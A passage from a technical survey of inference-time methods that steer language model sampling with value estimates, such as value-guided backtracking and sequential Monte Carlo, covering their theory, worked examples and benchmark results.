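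A developer who knows roughly how often the base model succeeds can sometimes repair the estimates. If every absolute error is at most $\varepsilon V(s_0)$, where $V(s_0)$ is the value at the prompt, adding $\varepsilon V(s_0)$ to every estimate meets the condition with an error of $2\varepsilon$. This sets a minimum estimate, so an underestimate can't reduce a prefix's probability to zero.

### Estimates that are exact for another reward

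Not every error grows with length. The steered probability of a finished text is

$$\pi(y \mid s_0)\prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\hat V(s_t)}{\bar V(s_{t-1})}, \qquad \bar V(s) = \sum_z \pi(z \mid s)\,\hat V(sz).$$

Each denominator is the average of the next estimates. If the estimates obey the averaging law, each denominator equals the current estimate $\hat V(s_{t-1})$, and the product telescopes to $\pi(y \mid s_0)\,\hat V(y)/\hat V(s_0)$. Errors at intermediate prefixes then cancel, and only the estimate for the finished text matters.

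Estimates that obey the averaging law are the exact values for a different reward, $\hat V(y)$. If they are all within a factor $\kappa$ of the true values, the total variation distance from the target is at most $\sqrt{2\log\kappa}$ at any length. Without the averaging law, the bound is $T$ times larger. Meng and colleagues add a penalty to FUDGE's training for predictions that break the law, and they justify it with a similar pair of bounds for KL divergence.

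The three-letter estimates violate the law at every step. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the average of the next estimates is 5% above the current estimate after the letter b and about 5% below it after the letter a. These mismatches multiply along the text instead of cancelling.

One way to guarantee the law is to derive the estimates from a second language model $\tilde\pi$:

$$\hat V(sz) = \hat V(s)\,\frac{\tilde\pi(z \mid s)}{\pi(z \mid s)}.$$

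The second model's next-token probabilities sum to one, so the estimates average out correctly however badly that model was trained. Researchers call such estimates an implicit value function. Rohatgi and colleagues think this averaging property may explain an earlier finding that implicit value functions guide individual tokens better than networks that output a value directly. But an implicit value function may be harder to learn, and steering $\pi$ with it just reproduces $\tilde\pi$, so the hard part is training $\tilde\pi$.

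### Adding and erasing tokens

VGB accepts ordinary estimates that break the averaging law, and it changes the sampler instead. The algorithm makes a fixed number of moves:

1. Start with an empty response. If a program can compute the final reward, use that reward in place of the estimate for finished texts.
2. Toss a coin before each move. On heads, leave the text as it is.
3. On tails, give every possible next token $z$ the weight $\pi(z \mid s)\,\hat V(sz)$, as in ordinary steering. Give the option of erasing the last token the weight $\hat V(s)$. Choose among all these options in proportion to their weights. An empty response can only grow, and one of full length can only shrink.
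4. After the last move, return the text if it has reached full length. Otherwise, start again.

On tails, the probability of erasing the last token of an unfinished text is therefore

$$\frac{\hat V(s)}{\hat V(s) + \sum_z \pi(z \mid s)\,\hat V(sz)}.$$

With exact values, the sum in the denominator equals $V(s)$, so adding and erasing are equally likely. If the current prefix has an estimated value of 0.4 but its continuations average 0.1, the probability of erasing rises to 80%. The algorithm therefore tends to backtrack from prefixes with higher estimates than their continuations.

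This is enough to use the late estimates in the second example. The probability of erasing is 65% after a 0 and 41% after a 1. The estimate therefore influences which digits stay, though it can't influence which digit comes next.

Without the coin, the response would have an even number of tokens after every even number of moves, so its distribution would never converge.

VGB generalises a random walk that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum published in 1989. Their walk used approximate counts of the solutions to a problem, such as the satisfying assignments of a logical formula, to sample solutions almost perfectly uniformly. Their walk is the special case of VGB in which all texts are equally likely and the reward is 0 or 1, so the values are rescaled counts, as in the earlier example.

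### Why the finished texts have the right probabilities

Picture all prefixes as a tree, with the empty response at the root and the finished texts at the tips. Give the connection between $s$ and $sz$ the weight

$$\pi(sz \mid s_0)\,\hat V(sz),$$

where $\pi(sz \mid s_0)$ is the probability that the base model's response starts with $sz$. All the connections at a prefix $s$ share the factor $\pi(s \mid s_0)$. Dividing by it gives the weights in step 3, so VGB moves along connections in proportion to their weights.

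In the long run, a walk like this spends time at each text, finished or unfinished, in proportion to the total weight of its connections. With that division of time, the walk crosses every connection equally often in both directions, so the division stays the same. A finished text has only one connection, and its weight is $\pi(y \mid s_0)\,r(y)$ when the final reward is known. This weight is the target probability up to a constant factor. Wrong estimates for unfinished texts change how much time the walk spends on them, but not the proportions among finished texts.

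The A/B example shows this with the overestimate of 0.03 for A. Suppose that one more token completes the text.

| Place | Weight towards the root | Weight towards the tips | Total | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty response | – | 0.077 | 0.077 | 28% |
| A | 0.027 | 0.009 | 0.036 | 13% |
| B | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 37% |
| Valid texts starting with A | 0.009 | – | 0.009 | 3% |
| Valid texts starting with B | 0.050 | – | 0.050 | 18% |

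Texts that start with A make up 0.009/0.059, or 0.153, of the finished texts, which is exactly right. Ordinary steering with the same estimates would start with A 35% of the time.

### Two guarantees and their running times

The stronger theorem assumes that the final reward is known exactly and that every estimate for an unfinished text is within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the true value. Up to a constant and logarithmic factors, VGB then needs

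$$T^2\,(1+\varepsilon)^4 \log(1/\delta)$$

moves. After that, the probability that the text is finished is at least $1/(8(1+\varepsilon)T)$, and the distribution of the finished texts is within a total variation distance of $\delta$ of the target. The factor $1+\varepsilon$ can be 2 or 3 and doesn't have to shrink as texts get longer. More accurate samples need only more moves, not better estimates.

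The $T^2$ arises because, with exact values, the text is equally likely to get longer or shorter at each move, and an undirected walk takes about $T^2$ moves to cover a distance of $T$. For 400 tokens, that is 160,000 moves, compared with 400 for ordinary steering. Rohatgi and colleagues also have to rule out the walk getting stuck in one branch of the tree, which it can leave only through the connection at the branch's base. They show that the walk uses this exit often enough, with a probability of at least $1/(4(1+\varepsilon)^2T)$ per move.

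The walk may stop at an unfinished text, so VGB may have to restart about $T$ times, which brings the total to about $T^3$ moves. Making the walk stay longer at finished texts reduces this back to about $T^2$, and the researchers suspect that algorithms of this type can't do better. Each move also requires a weight for every token in the vocabulary. When the vocabulary is large, VGB can instead draw candidate tokens from the base model and reject some of them. The number of draws depends on how much the exact rule raises the probability of any single token.

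The other theorem makes weaker assumptions. It doesn't require the final reward, and the two ratios $\hat V/V$ and $V/\hat V$ need to be at most $1+\varepsilon$ only on average over the target's texts, at each length. VGB then returns the text from a randomly chosen moment of the walk. After about $T^5(1+\varepsilon)^6/\delta^4$ moves, the following holds for all but a fraction $\delta$ of the target: the probability that VGB returns a given text is at most

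$$\frac{48\,T\,(1+\varepsilon)^2}{\delta}$$

times too low. For 100 tokens and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$, this factor is about 58,000, and $T^5$ alone is ten billion. As a practical promise this is worth little, and the researchers say they didn't try to optimise the dependence on length. What matters for the theory is that the factor grows in proportion to the length, whereas ordinary steering in both examples misses half of the target by a factor that grows exponentially.

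Neither theorem shows how to get estimates that meet its assumptions. For a network trained on the base model's texts, the guarantee is about the average error over those texts, one of the measures the counterexamples rule out.

### Stopping at the first finished text

In their experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues used a faster version of VGB that stops as soon as the text is complete. Their theorems don't cover this shortcut, and they acknowledge that it can bias the output. In the A/B example with the overestimate for A, the first finished text starts with A 21% of the time, compared with 35% under ordinary steering and the correct 15%. With exact values, the shortcut wouldn't bias the output in this example.

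The main baseline for VGB was ordinary token-by-token steering with the same value network. On the three-letter task with a trained network, VGB had a lower KL divergence from the target than the baseline did. Its advantage grew with length, although the longest texts had only ten letters.

Another artificial task reproduced the late value estimates. Its texts consist of groups of four or five binary digits. The base model chooses all but the last digit of each group at random, and the last digit records whether the number of 1s before it is odd. A text is valid if every group ends in 0. The next-to-last digit of each group therefore decides the outcome, but a network can't easily judge that digit because it is hard to learn whether a count is odd or even. The last digit shows the result directly. At an intermediate stage of training, ordinary steering was guessing at the next-to-last digit,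 which gives it about a one in a thousand chance of producing a valid text of ten groups. VGB erased the wrong guesses and found valid texts faster, even in actual computing time.

### Brackets

For a more realistic test, the researchers trained a small language model on strings of balanced round and square brackets, 80% of them square. They gave it a prompt of 16 round brackets, which it completed correctly only 2.8% of the time. They trained a value network on 10,000 of the model's completions. The table shows the share of correct completions and the number of distinct correct completions among 3,000 samples. A step is one token added or erased, including tokens in rejected candidates.

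| Method | Steps per text | Correct | Different correct texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Token-by-token steering | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| Best of 8 candidates for each token | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| Best of 32 blocks of 8 tokens | 544 | 89.9% | 70 |
| Sampling among 32 blocks of 4 tokens | 544 | 64.5% | 140 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |

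Choosing the best candidate for each token was more accurate than VGB but produced only 18 different texts. Sampling among blocks gave slightly more variety but far more errors. Neither method matched VGB on both accuracy and variety.

VGB took 23 times as many steps as token-by-token steering. Even with exact values it would need $17^2 = 289$ steps on average, so most of the extra steps come from the undirected walk rather than errors in the network. Momentum reduces the number of steps by making the walk more likely to continue in the same direction.

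The methods also couldn't use the final check in this comparison. Brackets are easy for a program to check, and given the check, token-by-token steering with restarts would have produced a correct text about every 29 steps. Restarts would fix the accuracy but not the distribution, so the researchers ran a second test in which every method could use the check. For 12 difficult openings, they compared the positions of the opening brackets with those in the target. VGB was closer to the target than token-by-token steering on all 12, with an average error of 0.25 against 0.39. The version with momentum did no better than token-by-token steering on this test.

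Rejecting whole texts gives exactly the right distribution and took about 600 steps per correct text. VGB took a little over 400 and needed fewer steps on 10 of the 12 openings. This is a modest reduction, and VGB's distribution is only approximate, but whole-text rejection should become much slower on longer texts.

For one opening, many of the first mistakes came at the fourth, fifth, sixth or eighth of 17 tokens. The average value estimate dropped quickly after a mistake, which gave VGB a signal to erase well before the last token, where the check makes every mistake obvious.

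### Test cases and sentences without the letter "e"

Rohatgi and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, to write a test case for a Python function that appends an item to a list. Every method used the true reward at the end, so all outputs were valid and the comparison concerned only their distribution. VGB's error on list lengths was 69.8, compared with 92.2 for token-by-token steering. Token-by-token steering had the smaller error on item types, but the difference was within statistical noise. The share of distinct test cases was almost the same, at 37.4% for VGB and 37.0% for token-by-token steering.

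In a related test, VGB was no longer more accurate on this task when the value network received only the language model's internal state at the latest token instead of an average over the response so far. The researchers suspect that the latest state mostly reflects recent tokens.

The last experiment needed no value network. The same model had to write a sentence of 32 tokens without the letter "e", which it managed in six of 10,000 attempts. The estimate was 0 after any "e" and otherwise $\alpha^k$ with $k$ tokens to go, where $\alpha$ is a rough guess at the chance of getting through one more token. For ordinary steering, $\alpha$ has no effect, because all permitted tokens get the same estimate, and the method is simply masking. For VGB, it controls how often the algorithm erases. If the base model gives permitted next tokens a total probability of $q$, the probability of erasing is

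$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha + q}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, this is 10% when $q$ is 0.9 but 67% when $q$ is 0.05. VGB therefore tends to back out of phrases that call for an "e". Masking has to continue from them, and one of its sentences contained "hamburgars". GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's sentences more coherent than masking's for $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.5, and a larger Qwen model gave them higher probabilities. Masking can also be slow. One text of 16 tokens took 148,251 steps because the base model put nearly all its probability on words with an "e".

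Sequential Monte Carlo methods work on the same problem by running many drafts in parallel instead of erasing.

### Rewinding to any earlier text

VGB can undo only one token at a time. In *Caterpillar of Thoughts*, Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari (2026) study algorithms that can resume from any text they have generated, and show that VGB's random walk is a special case. They aim to reach a correct answer in as few steps as possible, not to sample from a target distribution.

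Rewinding can save an exponential amount of work. If a solution has $n$ steps and each attempt at a step leads to a dead end half the time, a model that never rewinds completes the whole solution once in $2^n$ tries on average. An algorithm that returns to the last good step needs an average of $2n$ attempts at individual steps.

The optimal algorithm is simple. It uses $O(s)$, the expected number of further steps from $s$ under the best strategy. It keeps the text with the lowest $O$ found so far and generates continuations from it until one has a lower $O$, then continues from that one. It therefore never returns to a text older than the one it is extending. The generated texts form a single path with discarded attempts branching off it, which is why the title mentions a caterpillar.

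This depends on knowing $O$. Azarmehr and colleagues prove that the search stays reasonably efficient if the algorithm can draw repeated estimates with independent random errors. But if the errors can be arbitrary, even estimates within a few per cent of the truth aren't enough. VGB tolerates arbitrary errors of that size and much larger ones, although it uses estimates of a different quantity. One likely reason for the contrast is that a 1% error in a remaining distance of 1,000 steps is ten steps, which hides the progress from any single step.

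A variant of the algorithm solved 81% of puzzles in the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24, using about 15,300 tokens per puzzle. Tree of Thoughts, an earlier method that explores several partial solutions side by side, solved 74% using 19,200 tokens per puzzle. The variant's result is based on the better of two runs per puzzle.

### Erasing in the middle of a text

To correct the third token of a text, VGB has to erase every token after it. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (Jeon, Vuong and Tao, 2026) removes this restriction. Masked diffusion models can fill in blanks in any order, so the paper's algorithm, MDM-VGB, can also turn any token back into a blank. The value of a partly blank text is the expected reward when the base model fills in the blanks.

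Applying VGB's weights unchanged to this larger set of moves would make the walk exponentially slow. Jeon and colleagues therefore rescale the weights according to the number of blanks, to balance filling in against blanking out. They also multiply each move's weight by $\hat V(p)^\lambda$, where $p$ is the text with more blanks, except when the move completes a text or reopens a finished one. When $\lambda$ is above zero, the algorithm tends to blank out the tokens whose removal raises the estimated value most.

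Finished texts still appear in the right proportions in the long run. With single-token moves, the bound on the number of moves grows with the square of the length, as it does for VGB, but it also contains the factor $(M/m)^{2\lambda}$, where $M$ and $m$ are the largest and smallest estimates. If success is rare, estimates can range from one in a million to nearly 1, and with $\lambda = 1$ this factor would be about $10^{12}$. At $\lambda = 0$ the factor is 1, but then the algorithm picks tokens to blank out at random.

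The benefit of free choice is clearest in repairing faulty texts. VGB fixed 26% of invalid bracket strings with an average of 128 moves, and its momentum version fixed 81% with 76. MDM-VGB fixed 99% with 30 moves.

The results for writing from scratch were mixed. The table compares methods at a budget of 16 complete drafts. For molecules and DNA, success means scoring in the top 5% of what the base model normally produces. For proteins, it means closely matching a required structure.

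| Method | Sudoku | Molecules | DNA | Proteins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 92.9% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 8.7% |
| Best of 16 drafts | 99.3% | 41.0% | 50.0% | 73.7% |
| Value guidance without erasing | 86.9% | 39.1% | 5.8% | 15.0% |
| MDM-VGB | 92.0% | 61.3% | 41.1% | 62.0% |
| MDM-VGB with momentum | 100% | 90.6% | 70.5% | 82.0% |

Guidance with erasing did better than guidance alone in all four tasks, but plain MDM-VGB beat the best of 16 drafts only for molecules. With momentum, MDM-VGB did best in all four tasks. Starting from a finished but low-scoring text improved results further, raising success to 88.5% for DNA with momentum and to 97.7% for proteins without it. In that setting the program returned the best text it had found, so these two figures measure search rather than sampling.

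## Sequential Monte Carlo and correction by many parallel drafts

VGB makes its moves one after another, so extra hardware barely speeds up the writing of a long text. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) also corrects value errors along the way, but it writes many drafts, called particles, in parallel and regularly drops some and copies others. Engineers used the same idea, known as particle filtering, to track a robot's position long before *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Tan and colleagues, 2023) applied it to language models. The paper used SMC to fill gaps in texts, enforce syntax and find text that fits two prompts at once, with about as much computation as beam search.

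### Extend, reweight, resample

The program starts with $N$ copies of the prompt and repeats three operations:

1. Extend. The base model adds a token, or a block of tokens, to every particle.
2. Reweight. Each particle gets the weight $\hat V(sz)/\hat V(s)$, its new value estimate divided by its old one.
3. Resample. The program draws $N$ particles from the current ones, with probabilities proportional to the weights. It can draw the same particle several times.

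In the last round, the true reward replaces the new estimate, and the program returns one text drawn according to the final weights. Here is one step with four particles.

| Particle | Old estimate | New estimate | Weight | Chance per draw | Average number of copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 25% | 1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 | 50% | 2 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.5 |

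Four draws might give particles 1, 3, 3 and 2. Particle 4 then disappears, and the two copies of particle 3 continue separately. On average, particle 3 gets four times as many copies as particle 2, even though its new estimate is half as high. Particle 2 already got extra copies at earlier steps because its old estimate was 0.8, so using the full new estimate as the weight would count the same evidence twice.

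Resampling is random, so even particle 3 has a 6% chance of disappearing. Many programs therefore resample only when the weights are very unequal. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, which is 4 for four equal weights and 2.9 here.

### What wrong estimates cost

Without resampling, the product of a particle's weights over the whole text would be $r(y)/\hat V(s_0)$, because the intermediate estimates cancel, as in the telescoping proof. Resampling replaces high weights with extra copies of the particle, which on average preserves each text's share of the total weight.

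The A/B example, with its overestimate of 0.03 for A, shows how the correction works. With very many particles, 35% of them start with A after the first resampling, although the correct share is 15%. Suppose the next token finishes the text. Valid texts that start with A then get a weight of 1/0.03, and those that start with B get 1/0.5, which brings A's share of the valid texts back to 15%. The overestimate doesn't change the result, but it wastes computation by keeping too many drafts that have only a 1% chance of success.

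That holds only in the limit of many particles. With a single particle, resampling has no effect, so SMC returns whatever the base model writes. With exact values in the A/B example, the average share of B after the first resampling is 33% for four particles and 73% for 20, and it approaches the correct 85% as the number of particles grows. Always keeping the highest-valued candidate, as blockwise selection does, would push that share towards 100%.

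Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, give a formula that explains the remaining error. Let $\hat Z$ be $\hat V(s_0)$ times the product of the average weights at every step. It is an unbiased estimate of $Z$, the expected reward under the base model. If $\hat\nu(y)$ is the probability that a given run ends by returning text $y$, then averaging over runs gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat Z\,\hat\nu(y)\big] = Z\,\pi^*(y),$$

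where $\pi^*$ is the target distribution, however bad the intermediate estimates are. The output would be exactly right if each run counted in proportion to its $\hat Z$. In practice every run returns one text, so unlucky runs count too much. The total variation distance from the target is at most $\mathbb{E}|\hat Z - Z|/(2Z)$, and more particles reduce it by making $\hat Z$ less variable.

### Twist functions and how to learn them

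Zhao and colleagues call the value estimate in SMC a twist function. A twist $\psi$ assigns a positive number to each prefix. Multiplying it by the base model's probability of that prefix gives an intermediate target, the distribution the particles should follow at that length. The best twist is the value function, up to a constant that can vary with prefix length. For the KL-regularised objective, the best twist is the exponentiated soft value.

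The twist can also help choose the next token. If the program extends each particle with the usual steering rule, $\pi(z \mid s)\,\psi(sz)$ rescaled to sum to one, the weight before the last step becomes

$$\frac{\sum_z \pi(z \mid s)\,\psi(sz)}{\psi(s)}.$$

This ratio is 1 at every prefix when the twist satisfies the averaging law, so resampling corrects only for violations of that law. These violations are the errors that build up in ordinary steering.

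FUDGE learns from all the base model's texts, most of which fail when the constraint is rare. Zhao and colleagues instead minimise the KL divergence of each intermediate target from the true distribution of prefixes at that length. Their method, contrastive twist learning, changes the twist's parameters in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{target}}\big[\nabla \log \psi(s)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{twisted}}\big[\nabla \log \psi(s)\big].$$

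The first term raises the twist on prefixes of texts from the target, and the second lowers it on prefixes that the current twist makes likely. In the A/B example, a twist that rates A and B equally gives A a probability of 90%, while the target gives it 15%. Learning therefore lowers the twist for A and raises it for B until the two distributions match.

This direction of the KL divergence heavily penalises a twist that is too low for prefixes that are likely under the target. Such a twist would make SMC drop good drafts early. But the method requires samples from the target, which it is supposed to produce. If rejection sampling is too slow, Zhao and colleagues run SMC with the current twist and weight the finished texts by their true reward. Each finished text supplies one training prefix of every length.

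### Bounding the sampling error

Zhao and colleagues use two bounds on $\log Z$ to judge how close a sampler is to a target that they can't sample from directly. For the lower bound, they average $\log \hat Z$ over ordinary SMC runs. This average is at most $\log Z$ because $\hat Z$ is right on average and the logarithm is concave. For the upper bound, they start with one exact sample from the target and run SMC again, keeping at least one copy of the sample through every resampling. This makes runs with a high $\hat Z$ more common, so the average of $\log \hat Z$ is at least $\log Z$.

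Suppose $Z$ is 0.059 and ordinary runs estimate it as 0.020 or 0.098 with equal probability. The average log estimate is then 0.29 below $\log Z$. In runs that include the exact sample, the higher estimate comes up 83% of the time, and the average log estimate is 0.24 above $\log Z$. The gap of 0.53 between the two averages is an upper limit on the sum of the KL divergences, in both directions, between SMC's output and the target. A small gap proves the sampling is accurate, but a large gap could come from either inaccurate sampling or loose bounds.

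The first test used TinyStories, a 33-million-parameter model of children's stories, to generate stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Rejection sampling can need hundreds of thousands of drafts for this. Weighting finished drafts from the base model usually found no such story. With enough particles, SMC with learned twists gave tight bounds, even though the base model proposed every token. When the twist also helped choose the tokens, far fewer particles were enough, and resampling made no visible difference.

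Zhao and colleagues then measured how well each twist steers a single draft without resampling. The tasks were to generate toxic stories, one-star reviews (with GPT2-Medium), and 15 tokens that lead into a given 10-token continuation. Each cell in the table gives the KL divergence of the sampler from the target, then the divergence in the other direction. SIXO trains a classifier to tell target prefixes from base-model prefixes. The last two methods, PPO and distributional policy gradient (DPG), fine-tune a model to match the target directly.

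| Method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Infilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twist learning | 1.11 / 1.07 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 23.9 / 8.9 |
| Bootstrapped soft values | 1.52 / 1.42 | 0.94 / 0.81 | 31.4 / 15.0 |
| SIXO | 1.71 / 1.98 | 0.73 / 0.59 | 20.3 / 7.4 |
| FUDGE | 3.24 / 2.00 | 1.01 / 0.77 | 60.9 / 19.9 |
| DPG | 1.09 / 1.12 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 13.3 / 4.9 |
| PPO | 0.98 / 1.32 | 1.04 / 0.87 | 19.4 / 14.1 |

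Contrastive learning did best on reviews and was close to the best on toxic stories. For infilling, exact training samples are easy to generate, because the base model can write 25 tokens and the last ten can serve as the given continuation. DPG did best with these samples, and Zhao and colleagues recommend it when they are available. FUDGE had high divergences on all three tasks. The tasks used small models and short texts, so the ranking may not carry over to current systems.

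### Checks written as programs

Many developers write the intermediate checks by hand instead of training a twist. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun et al., 2025) divides these checks into those fast enough to apply to the whole vocabulary, such as a grammar, and slower ones, such as running unfinished code. When the algorithm extends a particle, it masks the tokens that the grammar forbids, then multiplies the particle's weight by the total probability the base model gave to the permitted tokens.

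That factor corrects the distortion from masking. In the toy model whose only permitted outputs are "a" and "ba", masking starts with "b" 40% of the time. Weighting "a" by 0.1 and "ba" by 0.01 reduces the share of "ba" to 0.004/0.064, or 6%, which is the correct share. The expensive check runs only on the particles, and multiplies each particle's weight by its new score divided by its old one.

Loula and colleagues tested four tasks with ten particles. For planning problems, the model wrote the goal in a formal language, and the compute-intensive check simulated a correct plan to see whether it reached the goal the model had written. For data science, the check ran each unfinished Python program on a test case, and the sampler resampled after whole lines of code. For database queries, the check looked for columns that didn't belong to the chosen tables. For molecules, it tested whether the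 unfinished string could become a valid one. The scores are accuracies, except for molecules, which are scored on how drug-like they are.

| Method | Planning goals | Molecules | Data science | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.063 | 0.132 | 0.213 | 0.531 |
| Masking only | 0.086 | 0.189 | – | 0.559 |
| All checks and corrections, no resampling | 0.257 | 0.404 | 0.346 | 0.618 |
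| Full SMC | 0.419 | 0.577 | 0.407 | 0.620 |

Resampling helped in every task except database queries. Correcting for masking improved accuracy only modestly, and Loula and colleagues suspect that masking distorts output less in these formal tasks than in ordinary prose. The slower checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token. In two of the tasks, though, those checks used a correct plan or a test case, which many users wouldn't have.

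*Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* uses checks to make a chatbot practise particular constructions with learners, such as "enjoy" followed by an "-ing" verb. A quick check rewards unfinished sentences that contain "enjoy", but it doesn't estimate a probability. A full parse at the end looks for the whole construction and determines which texts count as valid.

With eight particles, a model with 0.5 billion parameters produced the construction 98% of the time, up from 58% with one. The best earlier result was 96%, from a model 140 times larger. Part of this gain comes from checking several drafts. If every prompt had a 58% chance of success, eight independent drafts would include a success 99.9% of the time, though real prompts differ in difficulty. The paper reports that SMC also compared well with rejection sampling. Restricting the vocabulary to about 3,400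 basic word forms lowered accuracy from 95% to 85% with four particles, but eight particles brought it back to 94%.

A second experiment required up to six constructions at once, using checks that GPT-5.4 wrote and people lightly corrected. Llama 3.1 8B produced on average 71.6% of the required constructions with eight particles and 78.1% with 32, compared with 69.1% for the earlier FUDGE-based system. GPT-5.4 also wrote usable checks for 1,218 of the 1,222 skills in a standard English syllabus. With 16 particles, the Llama model succeeded on 89% of the most basic skills and 75% of the most advanced, while GPT-5.4 on its own succeeded on about 95% of both. Speed limits the number of particles. With 32, the Llama model wrote 60 words a minute, slower than second-language learners read.

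A program can also estimate values from rollouts, with no training and no special checks. *Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that intermediate targets predict the final weights best when they account for the future. Rollouts for every particle would take too much computation, so the paper's system uses them only to replace poor duplicates left by resampling. With Qwen2.5-7B, the system solved 87.8% of the problems on HumanEval, a programming test, and 78.4% on MATH500. These scores don't show how much the rollouts contributed, because the system also sharpens the base model's own probabilities, which helps even without a reward.

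### How many particles are enough

Golowich and colleagues prove an error bound for SMC under two conditions. The first is that the exact steering rule never multiplies a token's probability by more than a constant $C$. Without this limit, the base model may rarely propose a token that the target requires. In the A/B example, the exact rule multiplies B's probability by 8.5, so $C$ must be at least 8.5.

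The second condition limits the errors in the value estimates. It uses the chi-squared divergence between the correct distribution of prefixes and the one that the estimates imply:

$$1 + \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\hat V}{V}\right]\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\!\left[\frac{V}{\hat V}\right].$$

These are the two average ratios from the weaker of VGB's theorems. Doubling every estimate leaves the product unchanged. For the overestimate of 0.03 in the A/B example, $\chi^2$ is 0.17. If $\chi^2$ is at most $D$ at every length, the total variation distance between the output of SMC and the target is at most

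$$T\sqrt{\frac{C(D+1)}{N}}$$

for a text of $T$ tokens and $N$ particles. Each step adds an error of order $1/\sqrt N$ from averaging over a finite number of particles, and the errors add up over $T$ steps.

This bound is weak in practice. With exact values, 100 tokens and $C = 2$, it guarantees a distance of 0.1 only with two million particles, while most experiments use between 10 and 100. But the bound grows only polynomially with length, and it requires the estimates to be close only on average.

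Some dependence on length is unavoidable in ordinary SMC even when the values are exact. Suppose the base model writes random binary digits, and each 1 doubles the reward. In the target, each digit is a 1 with probability 2/3. With ten particles, SMC gives each 1 twice the weight of a 0, then divides the weights by their total, so each 1 gets a smaller share when many particles have a 1. This lowers the probability of a 1 to 65.1% on average. The total variation distance from the target is about 0.25 for a text of 400 digits and about 0.9 for 10,000 digits. The bias per digit shrinks like $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of particles, so $N$ has to grow at least like $\sqrt T$ to keep the distance from growing with the text length $T$.

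The variant SMC-RS, short for SMC with rejection sampling, removes this bias. It picks a random particle from the previous step, lets the base model add a token, and accepts the result with probability

$$\frac{\hat V(sz)}{\eta\,\hat V(s)},$$

where $\eta$ is at least as large as the biggest ratio between successive estimates. It repeats this until it has $N$ accepted particles. In the binary example, it accepts every 1 and half of the 0s, which gives exactly two 1s for every 0. Acceptance doesn't depend on the other particles, so a single particle is enough when the values are exact. With inexact estimates, the distance is at most $\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_t \sqrt{\chi^2_t}$, where $\chi^2_t$ is the divergence at length $t$. The expected work is proportional to $NT\eta$.

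Golowich and colleagues also add a rejection step around ordinary SMC. The algorithm accepts a completed run with probability proportional to $\hat Z$ and otherwise starts again, which gives each run the correct weight. With this step, roughly $T$ particles are enough if every value estimate is within a constant factor of the true value, and halving the error takes only slightly more.

Under that same assumption, SMC and VGB both take about $T^2$ total work, but SMC can finish sooner because it can extend all its particles in parallel and needs only $T$ rounds per run, while VGB has to make its moves in sequence. If the estimates are accurate only on average, SMC's bound implies about $T^3$ steps of work, compared with $T^5$ for VGB, and SMC's guarantee is stronger. Golowich and colleagues prove that if the two methods' random choices are matched, VGB visits exactly the same texts as a version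 of SMC in which each particle's number of continuations is chosen independently.

No way of choosing particles can do without extra particles altogether if it uses only the estimates available so far. The proof builds on estimates that come late, as in the VGB example. The value of a choice becomes visible only after a long block, so a method has to either guess or split its particles between the options. Inside the block, the same dilemma returns with fewer particles to spend on it. Golowich and colleagues show that such methods need at least about

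$$\frac{\log T}{4\log\log T}$$

particles, even if every estimate is within a factor of 20 of the truth. This is less than two for a million tokens, so the result matters mainly in principle. It leaves a wide gap to the known methods, whose particle numbers grow at least in proportion to $T$ when the estimates are imperfect.

### Sampling error when the target is known

To test the theory, Golowich and colleagues needed a target they could sample from. They used a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, with one prompt as the base model and with another prompt as the target. The exact value of a prefix is then its probability under the second prompt divided by its probability under the first. They measured sampling error by comparing the average log-probabilities of SMC's texts and the target's texts under both prompts. They could estimate these averages reliably, but comparing them is a much weaker test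 than total variation distance.

In one experiment, the values were exact and the base and target prompts varied. SMC with 32 particles made larger errors when the two prompts produced less similar texts, as the first condition predicts. In the other experiment, both prompts were identical and asked for a short story, so steering could only do harm. At the start of the text, the value estimates favored a different style, such as a news article, but they became correct by the end. Across 50 styles, the correlation between the error of the estimates and the sampling error was 0.81.

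The chi-squared divergences in these experiments were far larger than the number of particles, so the theorem provided no guarantee for them. SMC still beat best-of-$N$ and improved with more particles.

### Better values without better mathematics

The theory no longer predicted the results when Golowich and colleagues tested SMC on math problems. A small Qwen model wrote the solutions, and a 7-billion-parameter network trained to judge partial solutions supplied the values. With 32 particles and 100 runs per problem, SMC was at least as accurate as best-of-32 on the large majority of Math500 problems and more accurate on most problems from AIME, an American math competition.

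They then changed the sharpness of the network's estimates on ten Math500 problems and measured the chi-squared error, the theory's measure of how bad the estimates are, each time. The share of correct answers often rose as this error grew, even when the program returned a random particle instead of the highest-rated one. It should have fallen if accurate sampling were what mattered.

Their explanation is that sharper estimates remove more of the wrong partial solutions but also some of the right ones. Suppose a base model solves a problem 20% of the time, and half of its correct solutions use algebra and half use geometry. Estimates that rate every draft equally have a chi-squared error of 4, and a random draft is right 20% of the time. Estimates that rule out all wrong drafts but favour algebra over geometry by 999 to 1 have an error of about 249, but every draft is right. The chi-squared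 error grows without limit as the share of geometry solutions approaches zero, even though a user who wants one correct answer still gets one.

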